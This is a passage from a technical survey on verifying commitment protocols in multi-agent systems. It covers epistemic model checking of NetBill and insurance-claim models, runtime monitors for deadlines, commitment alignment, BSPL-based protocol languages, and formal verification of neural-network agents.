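The counterexample to the failed requirement is the run Start, Promised, Refused, Refused, and so on. If the real merchant cannot refuse, perhaps because a marketplace holds the goods, the designer needs to correct the model. If the merchant can refuse, rewording the promise will not remove this run, and the designer should change the protocol or settle for a weaker requirement, such as a refund after every refusal.

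A single run explains less when the formula involves knowledge. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Busard and Pecheur, 2012) gives the example of Alice, who picks a number between 10 and 100, and Bob, who may ask three times whether it is divisible by some number. The requirement is that Bob always finds out whether the number is prime. In the counterexample, Alice picks 19 and Bob asks about 2, 3 and 5. A standard checker shows only this sequence. It does not show that Bob is still unsure because other numbers give the same answers, and some of them, such as 49, are not prime.

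Busard and Pecheur therefore extended the model checker NuSMV to produce counterexamples shaped like trees. At each step of the run, side branches lead to a prime and a non-prime that Bob cannot rule out, and further branches show that the system can reach those states. For a merchant that never learns of a payment, the tree would show the run to Lost with a side branch to Unpaid. Such trees can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. They also leave some claims unexplained. When a check fails because *no* run from a state ever leads to delivery, the tree only labels the state with that fact.

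### Translating into an existing logic

A designer can also translate the model and the formula into a logic that already has a checker. There are three main targets.

The reduction by El Menshawy and colleagues from the 2011 version of CTLC to CTLK runs in polynomial time and needs little new code. It works because the 2011 definition makes commitment very similar to knowledge, and this similarity is also the main objection to that definition.

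Action-restricted CTL (ARCTL) labels the steps between states and can restrict a formula to steps with a given label. Busard and Pecheur use a translation of CTLK that labels ordinary steps RUN, the same steps reversed BACK, and steps between states an agent cannot tell apart with that agent's own label. K_m *paid* then means that every step labelled m leads to a state where *paid* is true, ignoring states the system can never reach. El Kholy similarly labels steps from a state to those accessible for debtor i and creditor j. A weak commitment to φ on condition ψ then means that ψ → φ holds after every step with this label. A strong commitment also requires ψ to hold after at least one such step.

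**GCTL\*** allows more complex statements about the steps along a run. Bentahar and colleagues used it to prove a complexity result. It is less attractive for everyday checking because the standard algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

Translation lets designers use existing, tested checkers, but they have to generate the extra steps correctly and read counterexamples in terms of labels. A dedicated algorithm adds new code that users must trust, but it avoids both tasks and may be faster. In a comparison by El Kholy, two translation methods took 287 and 631 seconds to check NetBill with six agents, while the dedicated 2011 algorithm took less than 0.01 seconds. El Kholy attributes the gap to the translation, though the experiments also used different logics.

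### How hard the problem is

Bentahar and colleagues proved that checking CTLC is P-complete for a model that lists its states. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem in polynomial time, and no other problem solvable in polynomial time is harder. They also state that the time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, but this may be an underestimate. Their proof counts the time for one reachability test, while step 3 above may need a separate test for each local state of the debtor. The time is still polynomial, so the P-completeness result holds.

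The problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of an ISPL file, which describes the components instead of listing the states. El Kholy proved the same two results for a logic with conditional commitments and operators for fulfilling, cancelling, releasing, delegating and assigning them. The problem has the same complexity for CTL alone in both cases, so adding commitments does not put it in a harder class.

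Both works say their measurements confirm the theory because memory use grew only polynomially, but a few measurements cannot confirm a worst-case result. The proof of PSPACE membership also uses a different algorithm from the tool's, which stores BDDs and can need exponential memory.

### The 2011 NetBill experiment

El Menshawy and colleagues tested their algorithm on NetBill, the protocol for selling digital goods from the earlier section on commitments. The full protocol has eight messages, some of which go through a payment server that checks the customer's funds, moves the money and issues the receipt. The model leaves out the banking steps and assumes that a merchant with a payment order can collect the money, so checking it cannot reveal faults between the merchant and the server.

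They checked seven properties:

| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E(¬*goods* U (*goods* ∧ C(c, m, *pay*))) | On some run, the customer is committed to paying when the goods first arrive |
| 2 | E(¬*accept* U (*accept* ∧ C(m, c, *goods*))) | On some run, the merchant is committed to sending the goods when the customer first accepts |
| 3 | E(¬*pay* U (*pay* ∧ C(m, c, *receipt*))) | On some run, the merchant is committed to sending a receipt when the customer first pays |
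| 4 | AG ¬(*pay* ∧ ¬C(m, c, *receipt*)) | Whenever the customer has paid, the merchant is committed to sending a receipt |
| 5 | AG(*request* → AF C(m, c, *goods*)) | After every request for a quote, the merchant eventually commits to sending the goods |
| 6 | EF Fu(C(c, m, *pay*)) | The customer can keep its commitment to pay |
| 7 | EF Vi(C(c, m, *pay*)) | The customer can violate its commitment to pay |

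All seven properties were true in all ten experiments, which ranged from one customer and one merchant to ten of each. The violation property begins with EF, so it is true if at least one run contains a violation. The guarantee that the customer never violates its commitment is therefore false in all ten models.

That result is a useful check on the model, because if no agent could misbehave, any requirement that agents keep their commitments would be true automatically. But property 7 does not show that the merchant would notice a violation or get any compensation. It also depends on the 2011 definition of violation, which can classify a state as a violation for reasons unrelated to any promise.

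None of the seven properties guarantees that anyone pays or delivers, because only properties 4 and 5 cover every run, and they require the merchant to have commitments, not to keep them. Property 5 should be false if a customer can ask for a quote and then leave without accepting, since in this protocol the merchant commits to sending the goods once the customer accepts. El Menshawy and colleagues omit the details of the model for lack of space, so a reader cannot tell whether it excludes such customers or whether the operator is true for some other reason.

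El Menshawy and colleagues' explanation of property 1 is also stronger than its formula. They say the customer will not commit to paying until the goods arrive, but the formula allows the customer to commit earlier. For ten pairs, they rewrote the formula to require a run on which no goods arrive until all ten deliveries happen at once.

One pair has 10 reachable states, five pairs have 11,545, and ten pairs have about 4.6 × 10^8. The running time rose from less than 0.01 seconds for one pair to 1 second for five, 426 seconds for nine and 1,128 seconds for ten. Memory rose only from 8.6 to 153 MB. For ten pairs, that is about a third of a byte per state, so the program cannot be storing the states one by one.

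### Insurance claims

In the next study, Bentahar and colleagues modelled how the Irish insurer AGFIL handles claims for damaged cars. The model's six agents are the insurer, a policy holder, a call centre, a repairer, an assessor and an inspector. The policy holder alone has 29 local states and 21 actions.

The researchers checked 59 formulas. The 28 stating that a commitment can arise or be fulfilled were true, as were three reachability, safety and liveness properties. The 28 violation formulas were false. For each commitment in their examples, one violation formula has the form ¬AG(C → AF Fu(C)). When this formula is false, every run eventually fulfils the commitment whenever it arises, a much stronger result than any of the seven NetBill properties.

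The other violation formula for each commitment, ¬AG(C → EF Fu(C)), provides no information because, as Bentahar and colleagues note, it is false in their logic whatever the agents do. If all 28 formulas follow this pattern, 14 of the results were certain before the checker ran.

The strong result also depends on how the agents were built. To demonstrate a violation, the researchers had to add an imaginary condition in which the policy holder fails to pay the insurer. MCMAS then returned a run in which the policy holder never pays. The original result therefore applies to a claims process in which everyone does their part, and a real insurer would also want to know what happens when someone fails to.

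With six agents, the model had 41 states and took 1 second to check. With 48 agents, it had about 6.9 × 10^12 states and took 14,477 seconds (about four hours), but only 132 MB of memory. Each additional group of six agents multiplied the number of states by about 40, so the groups seem to have interacted little.

### Conditional commitments and MCMAS+

El Kholy and colleagues extended MCMAS to conditional commitments and tested it on a new model of NetBill with up to ten pairs. El Kholy's later version, MCMAS+, also covers operations such as cancelling and delegating, and reached 15 pairs. Each pair comes with a third agent that represents the protocol, so 15 pairs make 45 agents.

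| Customer–merchant pairs | States, 2011 model | Seconds | States, conditional model | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | under 0.01 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 43 | under 0.01 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1,597 | under 0.01 | 20,736 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 88,055 | 2 | 3.0 × 10^6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 6.0 × 10^6 | 29 | 4.3 × 10^8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10^8 | 1,128 | 6.2 × 10^10 | 19 |
| 15 | not tested | | 1.5 × 10^16 | 46,807 |

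For ten pairs, the newer tool was almost 60 times faster on a model with over 100 times as many states. The two experiments used different computers and models, so the algorithm may not account for all of the speedup. Even with the newer tool, going from ten pairs to 15 multiplied the time by about 2,400, to 13 hours, and raised memory use from 66 MB to about 3.2 GB.

In the conditional model, one pair has 12 states and k pairs have exactly 12^k, as we would expect if the pairs never affect each other. The model with 1.5 × 10^16 states is therefore 15 copies of a very small sale. It is a good stress test for the software, but we can learn almost nothing about NetBill from it that we couldn't learn from a single pair. A market where customers compete for limited stock would be a harder and more informative test.

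El Kholy also let the formulas refer to commitments between every merchant and every customer. This raised memory use for eight pairs from 71 to 92 MB, but the model and its number of states stayed the same.

El Kholy modelled the diagnosis and treatment of breast cancer, with a patient, a physician, a radiologist, a pathologist and a registrar. The largest version, with ten patients, had 1.9 × 10^8 states and took 3.5 seconds to check. All twelve formulas were true, but they state only that commitments *can* arise and *can* be fulfilled. They would still be true if the physician sometimes found a suspicious mass and never referred the patient for a mammogram.

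These experiments show that checking commitment operators is feasible for small protocols and for many copies of them, but they provide little evidence about large commercial systems. The researchers built the models by hand from published descriptions, and largely the same group designed the logics, wrote the tools and chose the properties. None of the studies reports finding a previously unknown fault in a protocol in use.

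### Reducing the cost

Several methods can shrink a temporal model before or during the check. How much they shrink it depends on the system, and each method limits which formulas the designer can check.

**Partial-order reduction** avoids exploring different orders of events when the order does not affect the result. Suppose ten customers in unrelated sales each send one notice, one at a time. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, which pass through 1,024 states. If the formula concerns only the first sale, checking a single order may be enough, and that order passes through 11 states.

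*Partial order reductions for model checking temporal-epistemic logics over interleaved multi-agent systems* (Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu, 2010) adapts this method to formulas about knowledge. Two actions count as independent if no agent takes part in both. The algorithm may treat an action as invisible only if the action changes neither the basic facts in the formula nor the local state of any agent whose knowledge the formula mentions. If the formula contains K_m *paid*, for example, the arrival of a notice is always visible because it changes the merchant's local state.

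The method applies only to systems where one action happens at a time, though several agents may share it, whereas the NetBill models let all agents act at once. It also excludes the operator "in the next state", because the smaller model skips steps. In El Kholy's logic, accessible states are always exactly one step ahead, so the proof by Lomuscio and colleagues does not cover its commitment operator. Formulas about a commitment record can avoid "next", so they don't have this problem.

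**Symmetry reduction** treats states as the same if they differ only in which of several identical agents is doing what. In the model with 15 identical pairs, the checker can record just how many pairs are in each of the 12 states, which reduces 1.5 × 10^16 states to about 7.7 million. The formula must also treat the pairs alike. If it refers to one particular customer, the checker can treat only the other pairs as interchangeable.

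**Abstraction** removes detail from a model, for example by replacing a price in cents with whether the parties have agreed on one. If this adds possible runs but removes none, a safety property that is true in the smaller model is also true in the original. A property such as EF *delivered* may not hold in the original, because the run that delivers might be one of the added ones. If the abstraction also makes more states look alike to the merchant, the merchant knows everything in the original that it knows in the smaller model, and may know more.

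**Bounded model checking** searches for a counterexample of at most k steps. The program encodes this search as a formula of propositional logic and gives it to a solver. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, both this method and BDDs have handled systems with 10^30 states or more. Bounded checking works well for faults that appear early, such as the merchant's refusal, which takes two steps. If it finds nothing within 20 steps, a fault could still appear at step 21, unless the designer can show that 20 steps cover the whole model.

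## Checking compliance from outside while the agents run

Model checking needs a description of every agent. A customer dealing with someone else's software, whether a short script or a language model, usually has no such description, and the vendor may treat the design as a trade secret. But the customer does have the messages it has sent and received.

Venkatraman and Singh (1999), in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, build a model from those messages and check whether other agents have met their commitments. The check covers a single run, so it can prove that an agent's program violates the protocol but not that it complies. A merchant that keeps every promise in this run might still break one in a later run.

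### Putting the messages in order

A merchant may withdraw an offer before the customer pays but not afterwards, so the checker needs to know the order of events. The agents' clocks may disagree, and messages may arrive out of order. Venkatraman and Singh therefore use vector clocks. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent, all starting at zero. It adds one to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises any counter that is lower than the matching counter in the message to that counter's value. One list is later than another if at least one counter is higher and none is lower.

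The lists here have the form [merchant, customer]. The merchant's offer carries [1, 0]. When the customer receives it, the customer's list becomes [1, 1], and the payment the customer then sends carries [1, 2]. If the merchant receives the payment and then withdraws the offer, the withdrawal carries [3, 2]. This is later than [1, 2], so the withdrawal came after the payment. If the two messages cross, the withdrawal carries [2, 0]. Neither [2, 0] nor [1, 2] is later, so neither party had seen the other's message when it sent its own.

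Venkatraman and Singh assume that every message arrives and that nobody forges these lists. A merchant that wanted to back out of a sale after receiving the payment could label its withdrawal [2, 0], making it look as if the withdrawal and the payment had crossed in transit. Detecting the forgery would require outside evidence, such as a message service's record of when it accepted each message.

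Messages with no fixed order could have occurred in exponentially many sequences. To avoid checking them all, Venkatraman and Singh require agents to follow certain message patterns. For example, a merchant that delegates delivery to a wholesaler must tell both the wholesaler and the customer. The messages that create a commitment and finally end it then always have a definite order, so the checker can use the partly ordered messages directly. The patterns require a few extra messages.

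### What one party cannot establish

The patterns also ensure that a creditor sees the messages that create and end the commitments owed to it. Venkatraman and Singh prove that an agent reaches the same verdict from its own messages as it would from everyone's, provided it sees all the commitments relevant to the question.

Their main example, a fish auction, shows why this condition is necessary. The auctioneer names a price and the bidders answer yes or no. If exactly one says yes, that bidder gets the fish. If several do, the auctioneer raises the price and owes nothing at the old one. When a winning bidder refuses to pay, the auctioneer can tell at once. But a bidder who says yes and gets no fish can't tell whether another bidder also said yes or the auctioneer is cheating. The bidders can find out by pooling their messages. In a traditional fish market they don't need to, because everyone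 hears the bids.

Another solution is a central "institutional agent" that observes every message and tracks all commitments. Costantini (2014), in *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems*, describes such a system but points out that the central agent takes part in every interaction, so if all communication rested on commitments, another agent would have to watch it, and so on. Venkatraman and Singh avoid a central authority because using one would sacrifice many advantages of a distributed system.

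An observer also cannot establish exactly what another agent knows. An earlier section proposed fining a merchant that breaks its promise while *knowing* of the payment, but K_m *paid* depends on the merchant's local state. Evidence that the notice arrived shows that the merchant had the information then, but without such evidence the merchant might still have learned of the payment from its bank. A rule that outsiders can enforce should therefore refer to the notice's arrival rather than the merchant's knowledge.

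### A monitor for the sale

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the messages of running agents and reports which commitments are open, discharged or violated. Suppose that on day 1 the merchant again promises to deliver by day 10 if the customer pays by day 5. It also promises a refund by day 14 if it violates the first commitment. We call the two commitments Delivery and Refund. The monitor sees the offer, the payment, the arrival of the goods, the refund and the end of each day. It applies these rules:

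| New status | Delivery | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The merchant sends the offer | The merchant sends the offer |
| Detached | The customer pays by day 5 | Delivery becomes violated |
| Expired | Day 5 ends with no payment | Delivery becomes discharged or expired |
| Discharged | The goods arrive by day 10 | The refund arrives by day 14 |
| Violated | Delivery is detached and day 10 ends with no goods | Refund is detached and day 14 ends with no refund |

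Expired, discharged and violated are final. In the following run, the merchant delivers late:

| Event | Delivery | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the merchant sends the offer | conditional | conditional |
| Day 3: the customer pays | detached | conditional |
| Day 5 ends | detached | conditional |
| Day 10 ends | violated | detached |
| Day 12: the goods arrive | violated | detached |
| Day 13: the refund arrives | violated | discharged |

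The customer ends up with both the goods and the money. The monitor has applied the rules correctly, but the designer forgot to say what happens after a late delivery. One solution is for the customer to release the merchant from the refund by accepting the goods.

The monitor needs a clock because no message arrives when a deadline passes. If it applied its rules only when a message came in, it would report this violation two days late, or never report it if the merchant stayed silent.

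A monitor reports a missed deadline when the log has no record of the required event, so the verdict is reliable only if the log is complete. If goods due on day 10 arrive that day but the report of their arrival reaches the monitor on day 11, the monitor will wrongly report a violation. *Tosca* cites the advice to make time limits ten times as long as the largest clock difference and message delay. If the report is lost, the monitor will make the same error however long it waits.

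### What a finite log can show

Once day 10 has ended with no delivery, nothing that happens later can change that, so the monitor can report the violation immediately. By contrast, as noted earlier, a merchant can always still keep a promise to deliver *eventually*. Requirements differ in what a complete and accurate log can establish about them:

| Requirement | Can a finite log refute it? | Can a finite log confirm it? |
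|---|---|---|
| The merchant delivers by day 10 | yes | yes |
| The merchant eventually delivers | no | yes, once it delivers |
| The merchant never reveals the customer's address | yes, once it does | no |
| After every payment, the merchant eventually delivers | no | no |
| The merchant is able to refuse an order | no | yes, once it refuses |

In the fourth row, an unanswered payment may still lead to a delivery, and a merchant with a perfect record may ignore the next payment. A model checker can decide all five, because it examines every run of a model instead of the beginning of a single run.

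Venkatraman and Singh write their auction commitments with "eventually" and no deadlines, so an observer could never prove, while the auction continues, that the auctioneer had failed to supply the fish. With a deadline, the observer could prove the failure once the deadline passed, and the commitment would move from the second row of the table to the first.

### When honest parties disagree

Even if every message arrives, delays can leave two honest agents with different views of what one owes the other. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, call agents misaligned when a creditor infers a commitment that its debtor does not. The reverse is harmless, since a debtor that overestimates what it owes will not fall short of what its creditor expects.

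Suppose the merchant withdraws its offer while the customer's payment is on its way. The customer paid before it saw the withdrawal, so it concludes that the merchant owes the goods. The merchant withdrew before it saw the payment, so it concludes that the payment came too late. They also disagree if the customer rejects an offer just as the merchant repeats it. The merchant sees the rejection last and thinks the offer is closed, but the customer sees the repeated offer last and thinks it is open.

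Chopra and Singh propose five principles to restore agreement. They call one commitment stronger than another if it promises at least as much under conditions that are no harder to meet.

- Novel creation: an offer has no effect if the same commitment or a stronger one has held before.
- Complete erasure: cancelling or releasing a commitment also removes all weaker ones, but has no effect while a strictly stronger one holds.
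- Accommodation: a commitment that somebody has cancelled or released counts as having held before, even if the offer has not arrived yet.
- Notification: the creditor tells the debtor when the antecedent comes true, and the debtor tells the creditor when the consequent does.
- Priority: the protocol specifies in advance whether a cancellation or a payment wins if the two cross.

Under novel creation, the repeated offer has no effect on the customer, so both parties agree that there is no commitment. To make the same offer again, the merchant has to give it a new identifier. In the other example, the merchant must commit again to delivering if payments have priority, and the customer must release the merchant if cancellations do.

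Chopra and Singh prove that these principles guarantee alignment whenever no messages are in transit and the agents have sent all required notifications. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. Agents could agree on an order more simply by using acknowledgements, but a merchant would then need the customer's approval to cancel or even discharge a commitment.

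Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, found that the 2009 rules let separate purchases interfere. Suppose a customer pays for two books just as the merchant withdraws its offer of one of them. The customer's logic combines the merchant's two debts into one stronger commitment, so the withdrawal has no effect on it. If cancellations have priority, the customer must then release the merchant from the combined commitment, and so loses its claim to both books, or to all million if it had a million open purchases.

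In the new version, every fact and commitment has a transaction number, and a cancellation or release permanently ends everything in that transaction. Agents also must not add commitments to a transaction once they have inferred one of its facts, such as a payment. Messages can now arrive in any order without a priority rule. The proof now shows that the agents always progress towards alignment if they send the required notifications and every message eventually arrives. It no longer depends on a moment with no messages in transit, which may never come in a busy system.

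The parties can agree on an outcome that is unfair. Under the 2015 rules, a merchant could take a customer's payment and then cancel its commitment, and both parties would agree that it no longer owed the goods. Singh and Chopra (2009) separate agreement from compliance, linking alignment to interoperability and discharge to compliance. A monitor should therefore apply Singh's rule that cancelling a detached commitment counts as a failure to comply. The customer would also want a refund promise that survives the cancellation. That promise would have to belong to another transaction, but the 2015 language does not let a commitment combine facts from two transactions.

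Neither version restores alignment if the channel loses the customer's only notice of payment.

### Messages that carry their own evidence

To apply its rules, a monitor has to know which payment belongs to which offer. BSPL (Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), which Singh published in 2011, requires each message to contain this information. A version of the sale could look like this:

```
Merchant -> Customer: offer[out order key, out item, out price]
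Customer -> Merchant: pay[in order key, in price, out decision]
Customer -> Merchant: decline[in order key, out decision]
Merchant -> Carrier:  dispatch[in order key, in item, out request]
Carrier -> Customer:  deliver[in order key, in request, out delivery]
```

The sender must already know the value of every field marked "in" and must supply a new value for every field marked "out". The key identifies the order, and each order can have only one value for every other field. A customer cannot pay before receiving an offer, because it would not know the order number or the price. It also cannot both pay and decline, because both messages set *decision*. These rules restrict what agents may send but not the order in which messages arrive.

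Cupid, a language by Chopra and Singh from 2015, adds the commitments:

```
commitment Delivery Merchant to Customer
  create offer
  detach pay[, offer + 5]
  discharge deliver[, offer + 10]
```

The time limits are exclusive, so if the offer is made on day 1, the customer can pay until the end of day 5. Each agent stores its messages in a database, and Cupid translates "which commitments are discharged?" into a database query. The query can return only orders with a delivery message sent in time, whereas a record updated by hand could be marked *discharged* without a delivery. One commitment can also refer to the status of another, as Refund does.

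Because each agent queries its own database, the answers can differ. In the protocol above, the carrier reports delivery only to the customer, so if the goods arrive late, the customer can infer a violation but the merchant cannot. *Tosca* takes a BSPL protocol and a set of Cupid commitments and generates the missing messages, such as a copy of the carrier's report for the merchant. These messages let a debtor learn what the creditor expects and let a creditor learn when an expectation has ended. The paper sketches proofs that the extra messages do not create contradictions or dead ends and that agents can always restore alignment by sending them, though agents may choose not to. It includes examples but no measurements.

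*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) presents a way of programming agents to follow BSPL protocols. It places an adapter between an agent's decision logic and the network. The adapter stores the agent's messages and provides a partly completed form for each message the agent may send next. The agent fills in the forms it wants to send, and the adapter checks them as a set. If the agent tries to both pay for and decline the same order, the adapter sends neither message. Agents can safely resend lost messages because duplicates have no effect, so Kiko can run over UDP, a basic internet protocol that may lose or reorder messages.

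Christie and colleagues prove that Kiko agents never send a message the protocol forbids, and that agents with suitable decision logic can produce any run the protocol allows if all messages arrive. The first guarantee covers only the messages an agent sends. A merchant using Kiko can still take the money and do nothing, so the customer still needs a monitor for the commitments. Christie and colleagues leave a performance comparison with conventional systems to future work.

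BSPL protocols can be hard to write by hand, especially when several agents may set the same value. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) lets designers state who has authority, or "sayso", over each value. For instance, the merchant's sayso over the price can outrank the customer's. A "nono" declares two actions incompatible, and a "nogo" means that one action prevents another from happening later. A compiler translates the specification into BSPL, adding messages by which the higher-ranked agent either sets a value or passes on the right to do so.

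The Langshaw checker tests whether every run can finish and whether incompatible actions can both happen. One test protocol omits the rule that a buyer cannot both accept and reject an offer, so the buyer can accept, wait until the seller has instructed the shipper, and reject the goods just as the shipper delivers them. On a laptop, checking whether every run can finish took between 0.2 and 901.5 milliseconds for each of 13 small protocols. One protocol failed this test and two allowed incompatible actions. Names such as "Nonlive" and "Unsafe Purchase" suggest that the researchers built these faults in, so although the checker is fast, the results don't show that it finds unknown faults.

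### After a violation

Venkatraman and Singh suggest three responses to a violation. The customer can ask the merchant to respect the rules, warn other agents, or complain to whoever runs the market. That authority may ask for certified logs of the agents' messages before deciding whether to impose a penalty.

The monitor can report that the merchant missed the deadline, but not why. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) argues that software agents should be able to give explanations and demand them from others. It draws on research about human institutions, where accountability has no settled meaning; one review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 conceptions of it. In most descriptions of accountability, though, one party must explain its conduct to another that has a legitimate claim to an explanation. The first party gives its account,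 the two discuss it, and the second party reaches a judgment. The outcome can be a sanction, a correction, compensation or a change that prevents a repeat.

Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, not a tested system, but we can apply the three phases to the sale. The merchant is the debtor, so it must explain itself to the customer. If the carrier lost the parcel, the merchant is still accountable to the customer, but it can demand an explanation from the carrier.

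Now suppose the merchant says it never received a notice of payment. The customer shows that it sent one on day 3, and the bank confirms the payment. This evidence is consistent with a lost notice, but also with a merchant that received the notice and deleted it. The merchant's log cannot settle the question, because an honest log and an edited one would look the same, but a message service's record of deliveries to the merchant could. If the notice was lost, a reasonable outcome is a refund and a new rule that customers resend notices until they get a receipt. A fine may also be appropriate if the merchant deleted the notice.

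As Cranefield and Oren point out, agents therefore have to decide before any dispute begins what information to preserve. In the sale, both parties should keep the offer with its deadlines and every message with its order number and time, preferably signed so that the sender cannot deny sending it. They also need access to the records of the bank, the carrier and the message service. Venkatraman and Singh let an observer delete information about resolved commitments, which saves memory without affecting the detection of violations. But a customer may ask for an explanation after a commitment has ended, so the agents should archive the messages about it until the deadline for complaints.

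## Verifying agents whose behaviour was learned

The merchant in the earlier models follows a written rule, such as "after sending the promise, deliver or refuse". Suppose the seller replaces this rule with a neural network trained on simulated sales. The network's policy, the function that turns its observations into actions, consists of layers of units that multiply their inputs by weights, add the products and pass the result on.

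A verifier can no longer learn when the merchant delivers by reading the program, because no line specifies it. The inputs may be continuous, such as a price or the time since the last message, so nobody can list them all. If the seller retrains the network next month, the same inputs may lead to different actions. In their survey of robot control, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report that trained policies often fail in situations unlike their training data and that small, deliberate changes to the input can cause errors. Good results on typical orders are therefore weak evidence of how the merchant will handle unusual ones.

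### What a network knows

Interpreted systems define knowledge by sameness of local state, so the modeller first has to decide what a network's local state is. The obvious choice, the full vector of activations (the numbers that its units hold at a given moment), can distinguish too many states because irrelevant inputs affect it too. Suppose the merchant's network also reads its server's temperature, and the modeller builds the model from two simulated runs. The temperature is 21.3 degrees in the run that ends at Unpaid and 21.7 in the run that ends at Lost. The activations differ, so by definition the merchant can tell the two states apart, and K_m *paid* is true at Lost. If nearly every state in a model has its own activation vector, every network in the model counts as knowing nearly everything that is true in each state.

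The model is faulty because it has no state where the customer has not paid and the temperature is 21.7. Including every combination of payment and temperature would fix it, but a continuous input has too many values to list, so the practical alternative is to use a coarser local state.

An agent's knowledge can be defined by only what it observes now or by everything it has observed so far. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) takes the first approach for systems of AI agents, defining an agent's knowledge by the values on its input wires. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) take the second. In *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021) call knowledge from current observation explicit, and whatever the agent can also infer from history and experience implicit. In their example, a switch in one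 room controls a lamp in the next. Someone who has learned this and turns the switch on knows implicitly that the lamp is on, but doesn't know it explicitly until they walk next door.

A modeller can also group activations by their effect on the agent's decisions. We can compare the options using a merchant whose network has one memory unit with value v. Each day v halves, then increases by 1 if a notice arrives. The merchant delivers if the goods are in stock and v is at least 0.2. A notice on day 3 raises v to 1, but the goods are out of stock until day 6. By then v has fallen to 0.125, so the merchant doesn't deliver.

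| Local state | K_m *paid* on day 3 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's messages | yes | no | no |
| All messages so far | yes | yes | yes |
| Exact value of v | yes | yes | yes |
| Whether v is at least 0.2 | yes | yes | no |

Without a notice, v would be exactly 0, so any other value means that one arrived. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, v stays above 0 for 1,074 days after the notice. If knowledge is defined by the merchant's exact activations, the merchant knows of the payment for almost three years, although the notice stops affecting its decisions after three days.

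A history of messages shows what the merchant was told, which is what matters in a dispute over liability. A network computes its activations from its inputs, so if its memory always starts in the same state, its activations cannot give it more knowledge than its full input history does. But the full history includes the temperature and leads to the same spurious knowledge, so the modeller still has to choose which observations count.

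Dechesne and Wang's rule for security protocols also applies here. If the merchant must know something, the cautious choice is a coarse local state, such as whether v is at least 0.2. The cautious local state for a courier who must not find out what is in a parcel is everything its network has ever received. A coarse grouping can define knowledge, but the rest of the model still needs the exact values. For example, 1 and 0.3 both count as "at least 0.2", but the next day they halve to 0.5 and 0.15, and only 0.5 still leads to delivery.

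*On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) shows how to check what agents in a finite system know from their observation histories. A program called a state estimator tracks which states are compatible with what an agent has seen. To check what the customer knows about the merchant's knowledge, a second estimator tracks which results of the first the customer considers possible. Estimators can be exponentially larger than the system, and a network with continuous inputs needs a finite model before this method can be applied.

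### Proving temporal properties of the network itself

A verifier can also prove properties of the network's behaviour over time without reasoning about knowledge. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) do this for systems of several agents with memory in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. At each step, an agent's network takes an observation and its previous memory, and returns an action and a new memory. The requirements are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs of a system with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

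The networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In each case the output is a linear function of the input, and a yes-or-no variable can record which case applies. The system's behaviour over t steps can therefore be written as linear constraints, with one copy of the equations per step. A mixed-integer linear programming solver, which handles linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, searches for a counterexample within those t steps, as in other bounded model checking.

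This search is exact but can take exponential time. A faster method computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit and carries these bounds forward from step to step. The bounds can be too loose, as an example from Hosseini and colleagues shows. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1, and a memory z starts at 0. At each step:

- a = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- new z = ReLU(a − b + old z)

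After three steps, z is at most 2, because a is never greater than b and so z always stays at 0. The bounds cannot prove this. They limit a to at most 1 and b to at least 0, which allows z to grow by 1 per step and reach 3. The bounds treat a and b as independent, though both come from the same inputs.

Hosseini and colleagues combine the two methods. The bounds show, for example, that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU for b changes nothing and the solver doesn't need a yes-or-no variable for it.

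They also prove that no algorithm can decide every requirement that has no time limit. To prove that a requirement always holds, their program looks for an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system never leaves. The requirement must hold in every state in the set. To disprove that something eventually happens, the program looks for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal and can therefore repeat forever.

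The lasso algorithm has a flaw as printed. For each number of steps, it computes the set of states the system can be in without having reached the goal, and it reports a lasso when two of these sets overlap. Suppose every order goes from received to packed to shipped, and an order may start as either received or packed. An order can be packed at step 0 or at step 1, so the algorithm reports a lasso even though every order ships. A correct check has to find a single run that visits the same state twice before reaching the goal.

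The experiments used standard control problems, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check.

| Problem | Requirement | Recurrent units per agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | A pole on a moving cart stays nearly upright forever | 16, 32, or two layers of 16 | The two-layer network passed all four angle limits in 5 to 12 seconds each, and the 16-unit network failed all four in 2 to 3 seconds each |
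| Pendulum | A pendulum eventually swings upright | 10, 20, or two layers of 10 | Checks took from 32 to 8,626 seconds, and 3 of 12 ran out of time |
| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft's tilt is below a limit at step t | two layers of 32 | Checks for step 10 took 396 to 553 seconds |
| Simple Spread, with 2 or 4 agents | One agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning to one, within a time limit | two layers of 8 | Time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to 9 |

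It is hard to predict how long a check will take. With the 32-unit Cart Pole network, the program proved the tightest angle limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser limits, even though the tightest limit implies both. Hosseini and colleagues report a speedup of about ten times over their earlier method at the later steps of Lunar Lander, but their times for steps 9 and 10 show a speedup of only two to four times.

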